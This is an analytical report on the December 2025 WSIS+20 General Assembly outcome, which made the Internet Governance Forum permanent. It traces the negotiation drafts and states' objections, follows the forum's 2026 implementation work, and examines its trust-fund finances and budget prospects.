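# The December 2025 WSIS+20 outcome and the permanent mandate of the Internet Governance Forum

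## Why did the forum's future come before the General Assembly in 2025, and how was the text agreed?

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a United Nations forum where governments, companies, civil society groups, engineers and academics discuss public policy for the internet but do not negotiate treaties or vote on rules. For its first two decades the forum ran on fixed terms, which the UN General Assembly twice renewed. On 17 December 2025 the Assembly made it permanent. The decision takes up one paragraph of resolution 80/173, the outcome of WSIS+20, the Assembly's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS).

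### The summit and the quarrel over control

Governments held the summit in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Most of the agenda concerned development, especially how poorer countries could get online and benefit from it. Delegates drew up "action lines" on themes such as infrastructure, access to information and security, and UN agencies took charge of following them up.

The hardest argument was about who should run the internet's central functions. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses, and at the time did so under contract to the US government. China, Brazil, Iran and several other states wanted governments to decide as equals (the "multilateral" model). The United States and much of the technical community and industry defended having companies, engineers and civil society share the work with governments (the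 "multistakeholder" model).

The Tunis Agenda, the main document of the 2005 summit, was a compromise. It left ICANN's role unchanged, but in paragraph 72 governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a new forum for discussion, the IGF, which would have no oversight powers. They also promised "enhanced cooperation", a process through which governments could carry out their roles in international internet policy on an equal footing. They did not say how the process would work or which body would run it, and they have disagreed ever since about whether anyone has kept the promise.

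Their working definition of internet governance was no clearer. Under it, governments, the private sector and civil society were to develop shared principles and rules "in their respective roles", which supporters of either model can accept. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the text in resolution 80/173, repeats the definition unchanged in paragraph 88.

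The United States gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016, but the dispute continued. Russia's deputy digital minister told the Assembly in December 2025 that the present model "remains unjust and geopolitically vulnerable". According to the summary in Digital Watch's record of the 16 December debate, *Morning session* (2025), Russia wants universally recognised organisations such as the UN to manage the internet.

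### The forum and its terms

The IGF is best known for its annual meeting, which moves from country to country. Between meetings, volunteers do what the UN calls intersessional work in dynamic coalitions (open groups that form around one topic), best practice forums (which collect experience of a policy problem) and policy networks (which study a broader theme). There are also more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, which local organisers run themselves.

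The Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) to plan the programme. Since 2022 he has also appointed a Leadership Panel of prominent figures, who give strategic advice and try to raise the forum's profile. A small secretariat within the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) supports this work.

The forum had no permanent mandate. Its first term ran for five years from 2006, and the General Assembly extended it by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015. The 2015 extension was part of resolution 70/125, the outcome of the Assembly's ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which also called for another high-level review in 2025. The forum's mandate was therefore due for renewal in the same year as the next review, and states negotiated its future in a text that also covered electronic waste, sanctions, school connectivity and reproductive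 health. States that had no objection to the forum could still delay its renewal because they disagreed with other parts of the text.

### Five months of consultation, five weeks of redrafting

In March 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/277, which set the rules for the review. Two ambassadors, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, led the talks as co-facilitators. Only states could negotiate the text, but other groups could take part in consultations, and an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board advised the two ambassadors. Jimson Olufuye, a Nigerian technology executive who sat on the board, later told the Assembly that the board's creation showed the summit's multistakeholder character had survived.

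The review drew on a report and several meetings that spring and summer. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which tracks progress on the summit's outcomes, finished a twenty-year report in April. The IGF met in Norway in June, UNESCO held consultations the same month, and a WSIS+20 event followed in Geneva in July. On 2 September, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, sent one of its working groups a paper containing the co-facilitators' first text, *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025).

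Four revisions followed. The first, UN DESA's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), is dated 7 November. The others are dated 3, 11 and 13 December, the last of them three days before ministers met in New York. The passages on the IGF changed as follows.

| Text | Clause on permanence | Proposal on funding | Description of the forum | Dialogue among governments |
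|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | A "permanent forum of the United Nations", with nothing added | Secretary-General to make proposals, no deadline | "a unique platform" | No provision |
| 3 December | Adds a DESA secretariat, "appropriate staffing and resources" and UN budgetary procedures | Proposal due during the Assembly's 2025–26 session, with "a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions" | "a unique and global platform" | No provision |
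| 11 December | Same in substance | Same in substance | Same | Forum to consider a segment for dialogue between governments and other groups |
| 13 December | Same | Deadline stays, the "mix" goes | "the primary multistakeholder platform" | Forum to work on a segment for dialogue among governments, open to everyone |
| Adopted text | Same | Same | Same | Forum to work on a dialogue among governments with everyone's participation; the word "segment" goes |

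Every draft from 7 November onward made the forum permanent, and governments bargained over the arrangements that would come with that status. The UN DESA draft of 3 December specified who should house and staff the forum, which a declaration of permanence alone would have left open. In the same draft, states asked the Secretary-General for a funding proposal that would combine core UN money with voluntary contributions. That request was gone from the UN DESA (2025) draft of 13 December, and governments left the choice of funding source for later.

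The text reached the Assembly floor as draft A/80/L.41. It differs in substance from the draft of 13 December in at least two ways. It drops the "segment" for governments, and paragraph 57, on online harms, no longer lists "misinformation and disinformation" among the things that states should urgently counter, although paragraph 78 still has a softer passage on the subject. Both changes disappointed developing countries and help to explain the anger about procedure expressed at adoption.

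### The disputes behind the text

Late in the talks, the focus narrowed to "a smaller set of long-standing questions", according to *WSIS+20* (2025), a commentary by the London-based advocacy group Global Partners Digital. One was funding for developing countries. In the 7 November draft, states invited the Secretary-General to consider a task force on financing digital development that would include development banks and other outside participants, and to report to the General Assembly in 2026. By the UN DESA draft of 11 December, the task had been given to the ITU, which was to set up an internal task force within existing resources and report to the CSTD in 2027.

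Paragraph 67 of the final text keeps that arrangement. Developing countries gained something, because states now invite the ITU to establish the task force, whereas earlier they had only invited the Secretary-General to consider one. The task force must also produce concrete recommendations and monitor financial commitments. But it reports to a lower body, a year later, and brings no new money. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, which speaks jointly with China in the UN, welcomed the task force but regretted the lack of ambition. India called the financing commitments "largely procedural and deferred to future assessments", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

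Both also wanted an explicit mention of "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements that all states share a problem but richer ones should carry more of the burden. They did not get it, and India called the omission a dangerous precedent.

The wording on enhanced cooperation hardly changed between November and adoption. In paragraph 91 governments reaffirm that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, including those on enhanced cooperation. In paragraph 92 they recall a working group that had tried to recommend how to carry it out. That group finished in 2018 without agreed recommendations. Iran complained that the text treats the IGF as a substitute for enhanced cooperation, when the Tunis Agenda called for both. The United Nations' *General Assembly Speakers Push to Close Digital Divides* reports a related objection from Venezuela,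 which spoke on 16 December for a group of states that presents itself as a defender of the UN Charter. Venezuela said the forum's mandate does not let governments carry out their public policy roles on an equal footing.

This is a fair description of the forum, which has no power to make decisions. Whether that lack of power is a defect depends on which half of the Tunis compromise one cares about. With paragraphs 91 and 92 frozen, the dispute moved to paragraph 101 and the proposed segment for governments. The Group of 77 regretted that the final language there "has been weakened".

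States also disagreed about sanctions. Through 11 December, the drafts urged states to refrain from "any unilateral measure" that breaches international law, impedes development and hinders the well-being of the people affected. Two days later, the passage covered only unilateral economic measures and no longer mentioned the affected population, and that wording became paragraph 52. The Group of 77 and China called it diluted, and Iran wanted a concrete mechanism against such measures, including their effects outside the country that imposes them. Russia welcomed the language, Ukraine entered a reservation, and the United States defended economic sanctions as lawful and effective. The paragraph concerns only measures "not in accordance with international law", so a government that considers its own sanctions legal gives up very little by accepting it.

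Negotiators weakened the human rights section in some places and strengthened it in others. The 3 December draft still named six UN human rights treaties. On 11 December, negotiators replaced the list with a general reference to relevant treaties and removed "human rights defenders" from the passage on protecting journalists. They also added a passage limiting surveillance to what is lawful, necessary and proportionate. On 13 December, they replaced a request that the UN human rights office help carry out and assess the action lines with a reminder that it already does so.

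These concessions did not satisfy the critics. Iran dissociated itself from the human rights section, arguing that human rights were not a pillar of the summit in either Geneva or Tunis. Russia rejected the paragraphs on media and "information integrity" (77 and 78) and any digital mandate for the human rights office. In the machine-made transcript, Russia also names paragraph 119, but its objection fits paragraph 112, which mentions the office. Saudi Arabia and Iran objected to paragraphs 11, 38 and 79, which mention gender-based violence or sexual and reproductive health. Nigeria said it would read such terms in line with its own laws and norms.

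The remaining dispute concerned the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy that the Assembly had adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers many of the same subjects as the summit, including connectivity, data and artificial intelligence, and many delegations feared duplicate meetings and reports. The European Union stressed that the two processes complement each other, and Brazil wanted the new text to align with the Compact. The United States opposed any reference to the Compact, and Argentina distanced itself from it.

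Successive drafts moved towards the objectors' position. The November text referred to "integration", "alignment" and "convergence" with the Compact, but drafts from 11 December used "coherence" instead. On 13 December negotiators changed the text from reaffirming the Compact's approach to data and AI to noting it, which in UN usage implies no approval. The provisions on the Compact that remained were mostly administrative. Paragraph 122 provides for a joint road map, to be presented to the CSTD in 2026, and paragraph 125 refers to the Assembly's 2027 review of the Compact, to which the IGF will contribute.

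### The adoption and the complaints

The high-level meeting opened on 16 December. Guy Ryder, speaking for Secretary-General António Guterres, said making the IGF permanent would be "a key achievement of this review". The European Union said it had long advocated this step, urged every state to join the consensus, and presented the outcome as a way to protect what works while leaving room to adapt. Japan also backed permanence. India supported the multistakeholder model "except on matters of national security".

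China spoke the next morning and, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025), called for digital and green transformations to advance together. Iraq delivered a joint statement on the disputed clauses for the Group of 77 and China. A day earlier, also speaking for the group, Iraq had said that no single country or stakeholder should be able to monopolise internet infrastructure.

On the afternoon of 17 December, before the decision, the United States said that it had not called for a vote but had serious reservations about international organisations setting standards that would legitimise international governance of the internet. It supported the multistakeholder model. It objected to the planned AI fellowship and research programmes as bureaucracy and said that the text's references to disinformation and hate speech threatened free expression. It also objected to language on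 climate, gender and the right to development, and dissociated itself from anything in the document that contradicted these positions. Iran, by contrast, complained that the text provided too little intergovernmental control of the internet.

The Secretariat read out the expected costs of the forum clauses, and three more delegations explained their positions. The Assembly then adopted the document without a vote, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Amended Third Committee Text* confirms. The resolution is dated the same day, though some IGF papers give 16 December.

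Several delegations that joined the consensus criticized how it was reached. India said that the process could have been "more transparent and organized". Israel thanked the co-facilitators but accused the final stage of bias and incompetence. It also dissociated itself from a phrase in paragraph 5 about countries and territories under foreign occupation, which was not in the 7 November draft and which it took as an attack on Israel. The Group of 77 and China said that the lack of transparency at the end had raised doubts about the procedure, and that joining the adoption did not mean they were satisfied with every element. Iran said that the final week had no predictable framework for negotiation. These are accusations from parties to the talks, but they come from states that agree on little else, so they are harder to dismiss as the complaints of one losing side.

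Almost none of this concerned paragraph 99, the clause that makes the IGF permanent. No delegation named it in a reservation at adoption, and India, despite its complaints, specifically praised it as a step towards more predictable participation by developing countries.

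## What does permanent status change for the forum, and how was it received?

In paragraph 99, governments decide that the IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations", that DESA will continue to host the secretariat, and that the forum will have appropriate staff and resources under UN budgetary procedures. The forum now continues unless the General Assembly ends or changes it. As the trade outlet BTW Media cautions, the Assembly can still cut the forum's resources or revisit its design.

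The forum now has no end date. Reports that the Assembly extended it to 2035 are wrong. That year comes from paragraph 127, in which governments ask for another high-level review of the summit's outcomes. The mistake is understandable because governments also renewed the forum at the 2015 and 2025 reviews. They may well argue about the IGF again in 2035, but if they fail to agree, the forum stays as it is. Supporters no longer have to make concessions elsewhere in the text to keep it alive, and anyone who wants to change it has to persuade the other governments.

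### What the other paragraphs add

In paragraph 96, governments call the IGF "the primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues". This status covers only discussion, and only of Internet governance. Governments can still take a question elsewhere without bringing it to the IGF first, and other bodies keep all their tasks.

In paragraph 97, which is mostly praise, governments welcome the work of the MAG, the creation of the Leadership Panel, and the forum's growth from an annual meeting into a year-round set of activities. The panel was created after the 2015 review, so this is the first summit review in which governments have endorsed it. But they did not make it permanent, and a new Secretary-General could redesign both the panel and the MAG.

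The reporting duties are more concrete. In paragraph 98, governments ask the forum to report to the CSTD every year on its own reforms: better working methods, wider participation, closer ties with other digital forums and more substantive results. The Secretary-General's overall report on the summit's outcomes is due only every second year. Governments on the commission will therefore be able to question the forum's performance every year, instead of in a renewal debate every five or ten years.

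In paragraph 100, governments call on the IGF to send the results of its annual meetings and intersessional work to relevant UN bodies, and on those bodies to take the results into account. They name the CSTD, the agencies in charge of the summit's action lines, the annual WSIS Forum in Geneva and the UN Group on the Information Society, through which UN agencies coordinate their digital work. The duty is weak, because an agency can read an IGF paper and reject it without explaining why. But anyone asking an agency to consider an IGF paper can now cite an Assembly resolution.

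In paragraph 102, governments ask the forum to strengthen its work between meetings, support national and regional forums, and use "innovative, open, inclusive, transparent and agile collaboration methods". Most of this was already under way. The second half of the paragraph is a reminder that the IGF should continue as a platform for dialogue.

The forum keeps the powers it was given in 2005. Governments refer back to the tasks listed in paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, which include discussing, advising, exchanging information and identifying new issues. In paragraph 104 of the new text, the UN General Assembly describes the Tunis arrangements as "a sound foundation". Under paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, the forum has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions, cannot bind anyone and takes no part in the technical operation of the internet. The Secretary-General still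 convenes it.

ICANN and the five regional internet registries, which allocate blocks of internet addresses and record who holds them, therefore keep all their functions. BTW Media compares the forum to a library, which would not gain the power to license publishers by becoming permanent.

### From the resolution to a programme of work

DESA convened an expert meeting in New York on 14–15 April 2026 to discuss how to carry out the mandate. It met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The UN Secretariat invited about thirty people, some nominated by the 2025 MAG. The IGF's list of invitees (2026) includes officials, company and civil society representatives, engineers and UN staff. *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (IGF, 2026) lists the suggestions on which participants broadly agreed. Neither DESA nor the MAG has to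 follow them.

Participants wanted a multi-year framework for the whole forum, based on a "function-first review". The forum has accumulated many parts over twenty years, and in the review it would establish what each is for before merging, closing or creating any. Participants also asked for clearer roles for the MAG, the Leadership Panel and a UN "Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance", and suggested planning the work between meetings on a three-year cycle.

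They advised keeping the Leadership Panel at least through 2026, with more members from the Global South and clear terms for its dealings with the MAG. This advice requires little commitment, because António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 and his successor will decide the panel's future after that.

Some of the smaller proposals may matter more in practice. Participants suggested using a UN regional headquarters when no country offers to host the annual meeting. They wanted the forum to develop measures of its effectiveness and to track who gets speaking roles so that it can bring in new people. They also asked for labels that distinguish the secretariat's papers from those by community groups, and for rules on who may use the UN emblem. BTW Media is similarly concerned that a group can more easily pass off its own session report as the position of a UN body now that the IGF is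 permanent.

A report for public consultation was to be followed by a work plan with a timeline and named people or bodies responsible for each task. Meanwhile, the MAG started late on organising the annual meeting in December, holding its first open consultations for it on 24–26 June. In the IGF's *Words to action*, the MAG's chair, Jennifer Chung, called the condensed timetable "a golden opportunity" to act on the calls for a more streamlined forum.

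The MAG streamlined the work between meetings, largely out of necessity. The secretariat had told it on 3 June that only four activities could realistically get support, according to the IGF record, and proposed merging best practice forums into policy networks. MAG members backed the merger. From more than 60 proposals, they chose four networks on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure, as the civil society project CADE reported in *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026*.

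The longer-term questions went to a MAG working group on strategy. That group had not yet met on 8 July, when the IGF (2026) recorded preparations for the networks to start in August. The forum was therefore merging structures before its strategy group had begun work, the reverse of the order recommended in April. The IGF (2026) summary of the June meeting does not list the multi-year framework or the three-year cycle among the decisions. The MAG planned further consultations in Geneva for 7–9 September, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 to hold second open consultations and MAG meeting in Geneva*.

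"Policy labs" have advanced further than most of the April ideas. Participants suggested a one-year trial of small, informal groups that would quickly take up a new problem and write a short paper with practical options. In June, the MAG agreed to a pilot in Nairobi. The forum later invited entries for an Internet Governance Lab, which appears to be the same idea. Applicants had until 15 September to submit a proposal of up to 1,000 words on a problem connected with AI and the internet.

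At the Internet Governance Lab, a mixed group of participants will examine up to three proposals, testing their assumptions, feasibility and likely effects on an open internet. CADE's *IGF opens call for Internet Governance Lab proposals* explains that nobody will negotiate a text and that taking part does not imply support for a proposal. This is a sensible way to make a forum without powers more useful, because a government or company could use a tested proposal afterwards. But the lab is very small compared with the full Nairobi schedule that the IGF (2026) published on 5 December, which has 359 sessions in 14 rooms.

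### The dialogue among governments

Paragraph 101 could change the character of the forum more than permanent status itself. In it, governments call on the IGF to broaden participation, especially from developing countries, by "establishing and facilitating a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The text does not specify whether "participation" means that other stakeholders can join the discussion, comment at the end or only watch.

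Some of the states that wanted a governmental segment saw it as a response to the Tunis promise of enhanced cooperation, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Opponents feared a drift away from the multistakeholder model. If ministers settled their positions among themselves first, companies and civil society could only comment on the result. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported questions about "institutional balance" in the last phase of the talks. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, urged the forum's 2026 consultations to avoid "structures that limit or fragment participation".

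One reply is that the IGF already has tracks for particular groups. CADE points to the parliamentary track, and the IGF now also runs one for judges (IGF, 2026). This is only a partial answer, because parliamentarians and judges do not negotiate for their states and have never sought control of the internet.

Some members of the Group of 77 and China had wanted a separate forum for governments only. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that is generally wary of the UN's role, prefers the IGF arrangement to that proposal. In *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025), it writes that having governments work out their positions inside the IGF and then discuss them with everyone else is "not a bad idea" by comparison, provided the arrangement works as intended.

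In April, the experts tried to reduce the risk further by proposing a "Government Dialogue" adapted from existing formats, such as the high-level track and the ministerial-style meetings that host countries hold the day before the forum opens. In the dialogue, governments would say what they needed, including training. The experts cited as a model a meeting between governments and companies that Norway, the 2025 host, had designed with its participants. In June, participants in the MAG discussions strongly supported the idea, provided that the dialogue stayed within the multistakeholder model and did not duplicate the high-level programme. They also stressed that its objectives needed to be clearly defined.

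I would expect this design to reassure the opponents of a governmental segment more than its supporters, → 

because the high-level track already existed when those supporters were asking for something more. The April guest list also limits what the agreement there is worth. It included officials from the United States, the European Union, Japan and several European countries, as well as Egypt and Uganda, but none from China, Russia, India, Iran or Iraq.

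The African Telecommunications Union will hold a session in Nairobi on 14 December about government participation, with partners including the Internet Society, the ITU and Kenya's communications regulator. ICANN will take part, according to CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026*.

### The welcome and the doubts

Most non-governmental groups were pleased with the December decision. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025), Israel Rosas, a director at the Internet Society, called it "a significant victory" that lets the IGF community plan for the long term. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a veteran scholar of internet governance, spoke of "a small light of hope" in heise online's *Internet Governance*.

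The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, an alliance of technical organisations, said the permanent mandate was one of the priorities it had pressed for. It also praised the two co-facilitators for an inclusive and transparent process, according to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*. Several governments had complained of the opposite a day earlier. Both accounts may be fair, since outside groups had months of consultation and the governments' complaints were mostly about the final days.

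ICANN has an obvious interest in a lasting forum that cannot give it orders, and it has responded mainly by taking part. The UN Secretariat invited Theresa Swinehart, an ICANN senior vice president, to the April meeting, and ICANN's chief executive, Kurtis Lindqvist, is due to speak in Nairobi about barriers to participation.

The decision may give the UN Economic Commission for Africa a larger role. Mactar Seck, one of its officials, was on the guest list for the April event, where participants recommended that the IGF formally recognise the UN's regional commissions and work with them to support national forums.

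The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, values the forum as a place to argue about internet shutdowns, censorship and corporate accountability. APC (2026) wrote on 3 December that the forum plays a central role in digital governance "despite challenges faced".

Even supporters worry that the forum, though permanent, is still only a place for discussion. Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen, an adviser to APC, wrote in CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* that permanence "is only the beginning". In their longer paper, *Beyond Permanence* (2026), they propose connecting the national, regional and global forums, building up knowledge from year to year, and getting results to decision-makers in time for them to use.

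The Social Web Foundation's *Shaping What Comes Next*, an account by a participant in the April meeting, compares the forum with the bodies that set technical standards, whose work is also influential because of who takes part. The comparison is a little generous to the IGF, because companies follow technical standards knowing that their products may otherwise not work with others, while a government that ignores an IGF paper faces no such penalty.

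Other critics think the forum has become too official. CircleID's *Why the IGF Now Sits at the Fault Line* argues that an institution meant to be light and provisional has gained institutional weight with hardly any debate. The Internet Governance Project had wanted to end the summit process and make the IGF permanent outside the UN, alongside ICANN and the address registries. It thinks the Assembly has instead brought the forum into the UN bureaucracy, where the forum may either spread multistakeholder practices or lose them.

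That overstates the break with the past. The Secretary-General had convened the forum from the start, and paragraph 99 provides for a "continued" secretariat in DESA. The group has a stronger case against the old formula "in their respective roles", which reserves international public policy for states, although companies and engineers have long helped to make policy for domain names, routing and online content. The group also notes that governments nowhere formally recognised the end of US control over the domain name system.

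David Souter, who was lead author of the CSTD's twenty-year report and advised on the negotiations, has doubts about the summit framework as a whole. In November 2026 he wrote in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society* that the summit is no longer the single point of reference it seemed to be two decades ago. Governments now deal with digital questions in the Global Digital Compact, in talks on cybercrime, and in negotiations on trade, health and defence. He calls the resolution "largely rhetorical and aspirational", but says this is not a criticism, because nothing more was feasible in such a divided world.

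Souter himself offers one reply when he notes that many governments, especially in the Global South, say the summit's action lines have helped them organise their own digital policies. *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026) likewise ranks the summit among the UN's most influential experiments in digital governance. A second reply concerns only the forum. The Internet Society pointed to the cancellation of RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, as a sign of how quickly open meeting places can disappear. If others disappear too, the IGF could become more valuable even as the summit that created it becomes less important.

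## Who pays for the forum and its secretariat?

Voluntary donors pay for the IGF's secretariat, and a host government pays for the annual meeting. This was the arrangement before December 2025, and the public record shows no change since. The UN calls this kind of money "extra-budgetary" because it is outside the regular budget, to which every member state must contribute.

### The trust fund and the host

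DESA manages a trust fund for the forum. Governments, companies, technical organisations and civil society groups contribute to it voluntarily. According to the Internet Governance Forum's description of its finances, the fund covers the secretariat's staff and running costs, fellowships, and travel for MAG members from developing countries. It also supports some of the work between annual meetings.

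The Internet Society, a long-standing donor, told the General Assembly in December 2025 that it funds the global forum and many national and regional ones, according to Digital Watch. Small donors can give through the Internet Governance Forum Support Association, which pools their money, contributes to the trust fund and helps national and regional forums.

The host government signs an agreement with DESA and covers the organisational and conference costs of the annual meeting. This makes the forum cheap for the UN, but a government has to volunteer every year. The experts who met in April 2026 suggested holding the meeting at a UN regional headquarters as a fallback, without specifying who would then pay. They also wanted the forum to explore co-hosting, including between countries with different levels of resources, according to the IGF summary.

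### The 2025 accounts

The trust fund took in more than it spent in 2025. Donors contributed $2,424,841, and investments earned another $95,341. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026), which the UN's finance division certified on 13 March, puts spending at $1,903,939.

| Spending in 2025 | US dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,170,062 | 61% |
| Travel | 377,097 | 20% |
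| UN support charge | 219,023 | 12% |
| Transfers and grants | 92,546 | 5% |
| Operating costs, equipment and contracts | 45,211 | 2% |
| Total | 1,903,939 | 100% |

The UN's support charge for administering the money comes to 13 per cent of the fund's direct spending.

The surplus for the year was $616,243, so contributions could have fallen by a quarter and the fund would still have covered its costs. With money left from earlier years and a small exchange-rate gain, the balance on 31 December was $3,378,822, enough for about 21 months at the 2025 rate of spending. That balance includes $130,972 in pledges that donors had not yet paid. Without them, the money would last a little over 20 months.

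The forum had a healthy balance when governments made it permanent, but every donor can stop giving, which makes it risky to hire people for the long term. The operation is also small for what it supports. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) lists more than 100 open online meetings, plus more than twenty meetings of the MAG and its working groups, and an annual meeting with over 9,000 participants. Even with its healthy balance, the secretariat offered to support only four activities between meetings in 2026.

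### What the two clauses promise

Paragraph 99 of the resolution puts the secretariat in DESA "on a stable and sustainable basis with appropriate staffing and resources" and requires this to be done "in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures". Governments did not define "appropriate".

The added phrase matters because those procedures require the Assembly's Fifth Committee, in which all 193 member states sit, to examine requests for money from the regular budget before the Assembly approves them. A resolution on internet policy can give the UN a new task, but the posts and money for it need a separate decision. Paragraph 99 also does not commit governments to using the regular budget, so DESA could argue that a trust fund with enough money meets the requirement.

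In paragraph 103, governments call for a stronger secretariat so that the forum can keep developing and improving, and can support national and regional forums and work between meetings. They "invite" the Secretary-General, with DESA's help, to submit a proposal to the Assembly during its eightieth session "to ensure sustainable funding for the Forum".

"Invite" is a weaker verb than "request", which the UN General Assembly uses in paragraph 98 when it tells the forum to report every year. But the proposal is about funding for the forum as a whole, so the Secretary-General could also address the annual meeting and travel for participants from poorer countries. Negotiators had removed the "mix" of core and voluntary money from the draft four days before adoption, so he could satisfy the clause with only a plan for better fundraising.

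### What followed

Just before the adoption, the UN Secretariat gave the Assembly a cost estimate, which appears in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Carrying out paragraphs 99 and 103 of the outcome document would require $1,266,400 for DESA, including six posts: one director, one senior officer, two lower-ranking professionals and two administrative staff. Three other UN offices would need a total of $162,700, nearly all of it for the department that services meetings. These figures exclude staff assessment, an internal tax on UN salaries.

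The Secretariat estimated what the new tasks would need, and the Assembly approved no money by adopting the resolution. Digital Watch adds these estimates up to $1,429,100 and wrongly describes the money as "allocated".

Still, the estimate shows how much a serious commitment would cost. DESA's part alone is larger than the trust fund's entire staff bill for 2025, so the UN could have used it to take over the cost of the existing team or roughly double its size. The sum is only about 0.04 per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2026.

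The Secretariat did not state which year the figures covered. The statement as read out contained no request for extra money in 2026. Needs for 2027 and later would go into the proposed budgets for those years. The Secretariat warned that it could carry out the new tasks only if it had enough cash.

The Assembly settled the 2026 budget thirteen days later. It gave the IGF nothing from the contingency fund, an allowance for new tasks that arise after the Secretary-General has drafted the budget. The UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), resolution 80/243, charged $12,010,700 to that fund, of which $400,000 was for multilingualism and the rest was for decisions of the Human Rights Council.

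The fund could have covered the forum, since governments left $15,869,600 of the allowance unused, about eleven times the estimate for the IGF. In the same resolution they created 13 posts for human rights work, ten of them for an investigative mechanism on Afghanistan, so new posts were possible even in a year of cuts. The more likely explanation is that nobody sought the IGF posts for 2026.

Later decisions do not seem to have changed this. The United Nations' *Resolutions & Decisions of the 80th session*, the Fifth Committee's list for the whole session, has no entry on IGF funding and nothing under its heading for the budget implications of draft resolutions. The list gives only titles, so it does not rule out a provision on the forum within a broader text, such as the second part of resolution 80/243, which the Assembly adopted in April 2026. But the Internet Governance Forum's funding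 page still describes the secretariat's activities as paid for by voluntary contributions.

Section 9 of the proposed budget for 2027, document A/81/6, covers DESA. The UN library's record of the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2027* (2026) lists part A of that section, the programme plan. Part B, which covers requests for posts and money, was still to come when the library made the entry, so it remains unclear whether the Secretary-General has asked for the six posts.

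The funding proposal is missing from the public record. The secretariat's progress report of January 2026 listed it among the tasks arising from the resolution, but the Fifth Committee's list of decisions does not mention it. The United Nations' *List of documents relating to the proposed programme plan and budget* for 2027 does not include a separate report on the subject either, although it left space for documents still to be determined. The Secretary-General may have included the proposal in the 2027 budget or sent it to the Assembly by another route. If he did neither, he missed the deadline, since the eightieth session ended in September 2026.

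The UN runs the secretariat as a "project", even though the forum is now permanent, and sets out the secretariat's terms of reference in a project document. The document for the next phase is also late, and the forum's funding page lists it as "To be provided".

### Partial support from a shrinking budget

The experts who met in April did not expect the regular budget to take over. They expected it to give partial support, with voluntary money still covering most of the costs of staff, premises and activities, and they wanted the secretariat's community to be told so clearly. → 

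They recommended more varied donors, including telecoms operators and technology companies, and wanted the Leadership Panel to help raise money. More corporate money would make the forum less dependent on a few governments, but it would come from companies whose regulation the forum discusses.

The April forecast does not fit well with the December estimate. If the regular budget paid for six posts and the trust fund kept all its present staff, the UN would cover about half of the staff costs. Participants who expected voluntary money to pay for most of the staff were probably counting on fewer than six UN-funded posts, or on a much larger secretariat. The second seems unlikely, given the state of the UN's finances.

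In October 2025, Guterres warned the Fifth Committee that the UN risked bankruptcy and proposed cutting $577 million and 2,681 posts for 2026, according to a United Nations press release. The Assembly later approved $3.45 billion, about $270 million less than in 2025, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts. Late and incomplete payments by member states complicated the budget talks, according to *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, an article from IISD, a Canadian-based think tank on sustainable development.

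The next budget will probably be smaller again. On 13 October 2026, Guterres proposed cutting the 2027 budget by $40.8 million, or 1.2 per cent. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that the UN Secretariat had by then lost 3,116 regular posts, and that Guterres wanted to abolish some high-level posts and downgrade 14 senior ones. These cuts make it a difficult time to request a new director and five other staff, even though they would cost little.

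Even if the Assembly approves a budget in full, a post may stay empty because the UN cannot spend money that member states have not paid. In resolution 80/243, governments acknowledged that saving cash is not a lasting solution and that they have to pay "on time, in full and without conditions". They also decided that, from January 2026, budget credits due to a member state would first go towards any arrears.

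The regular budget is short of cash, which weakens the usual case for using it to fund the IGF. The trust fund, by contrast, has well over a year's spending in hand. In normal times, a post on the regular budget is safer than one that depends on donors, and all member states share the cost. But regular funding also gives governments that dislike the forum a say over its staff in every budget negotiation. Funding a few core staff posts from the regular budget and everything else from donations would protect the forum better than relying on either source alone.

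### The complaint about accessibility

Two weeks before the Nairobi meeting, Muhammad Shabbir, head of the company Pathfinder Solutions, argued that budget cuts were shutting out people with disabilities. In *The First Casualty*, published on CircleID on 28 November 2026, he writes that institutions under financial pressure tend to cut captioning, sign language interpretation and accessible platforms early. He argues that when institutions offer these services one year and withdraw them the next, people with disabilities learn that their inclusion is conditional and lose trust in the institution.

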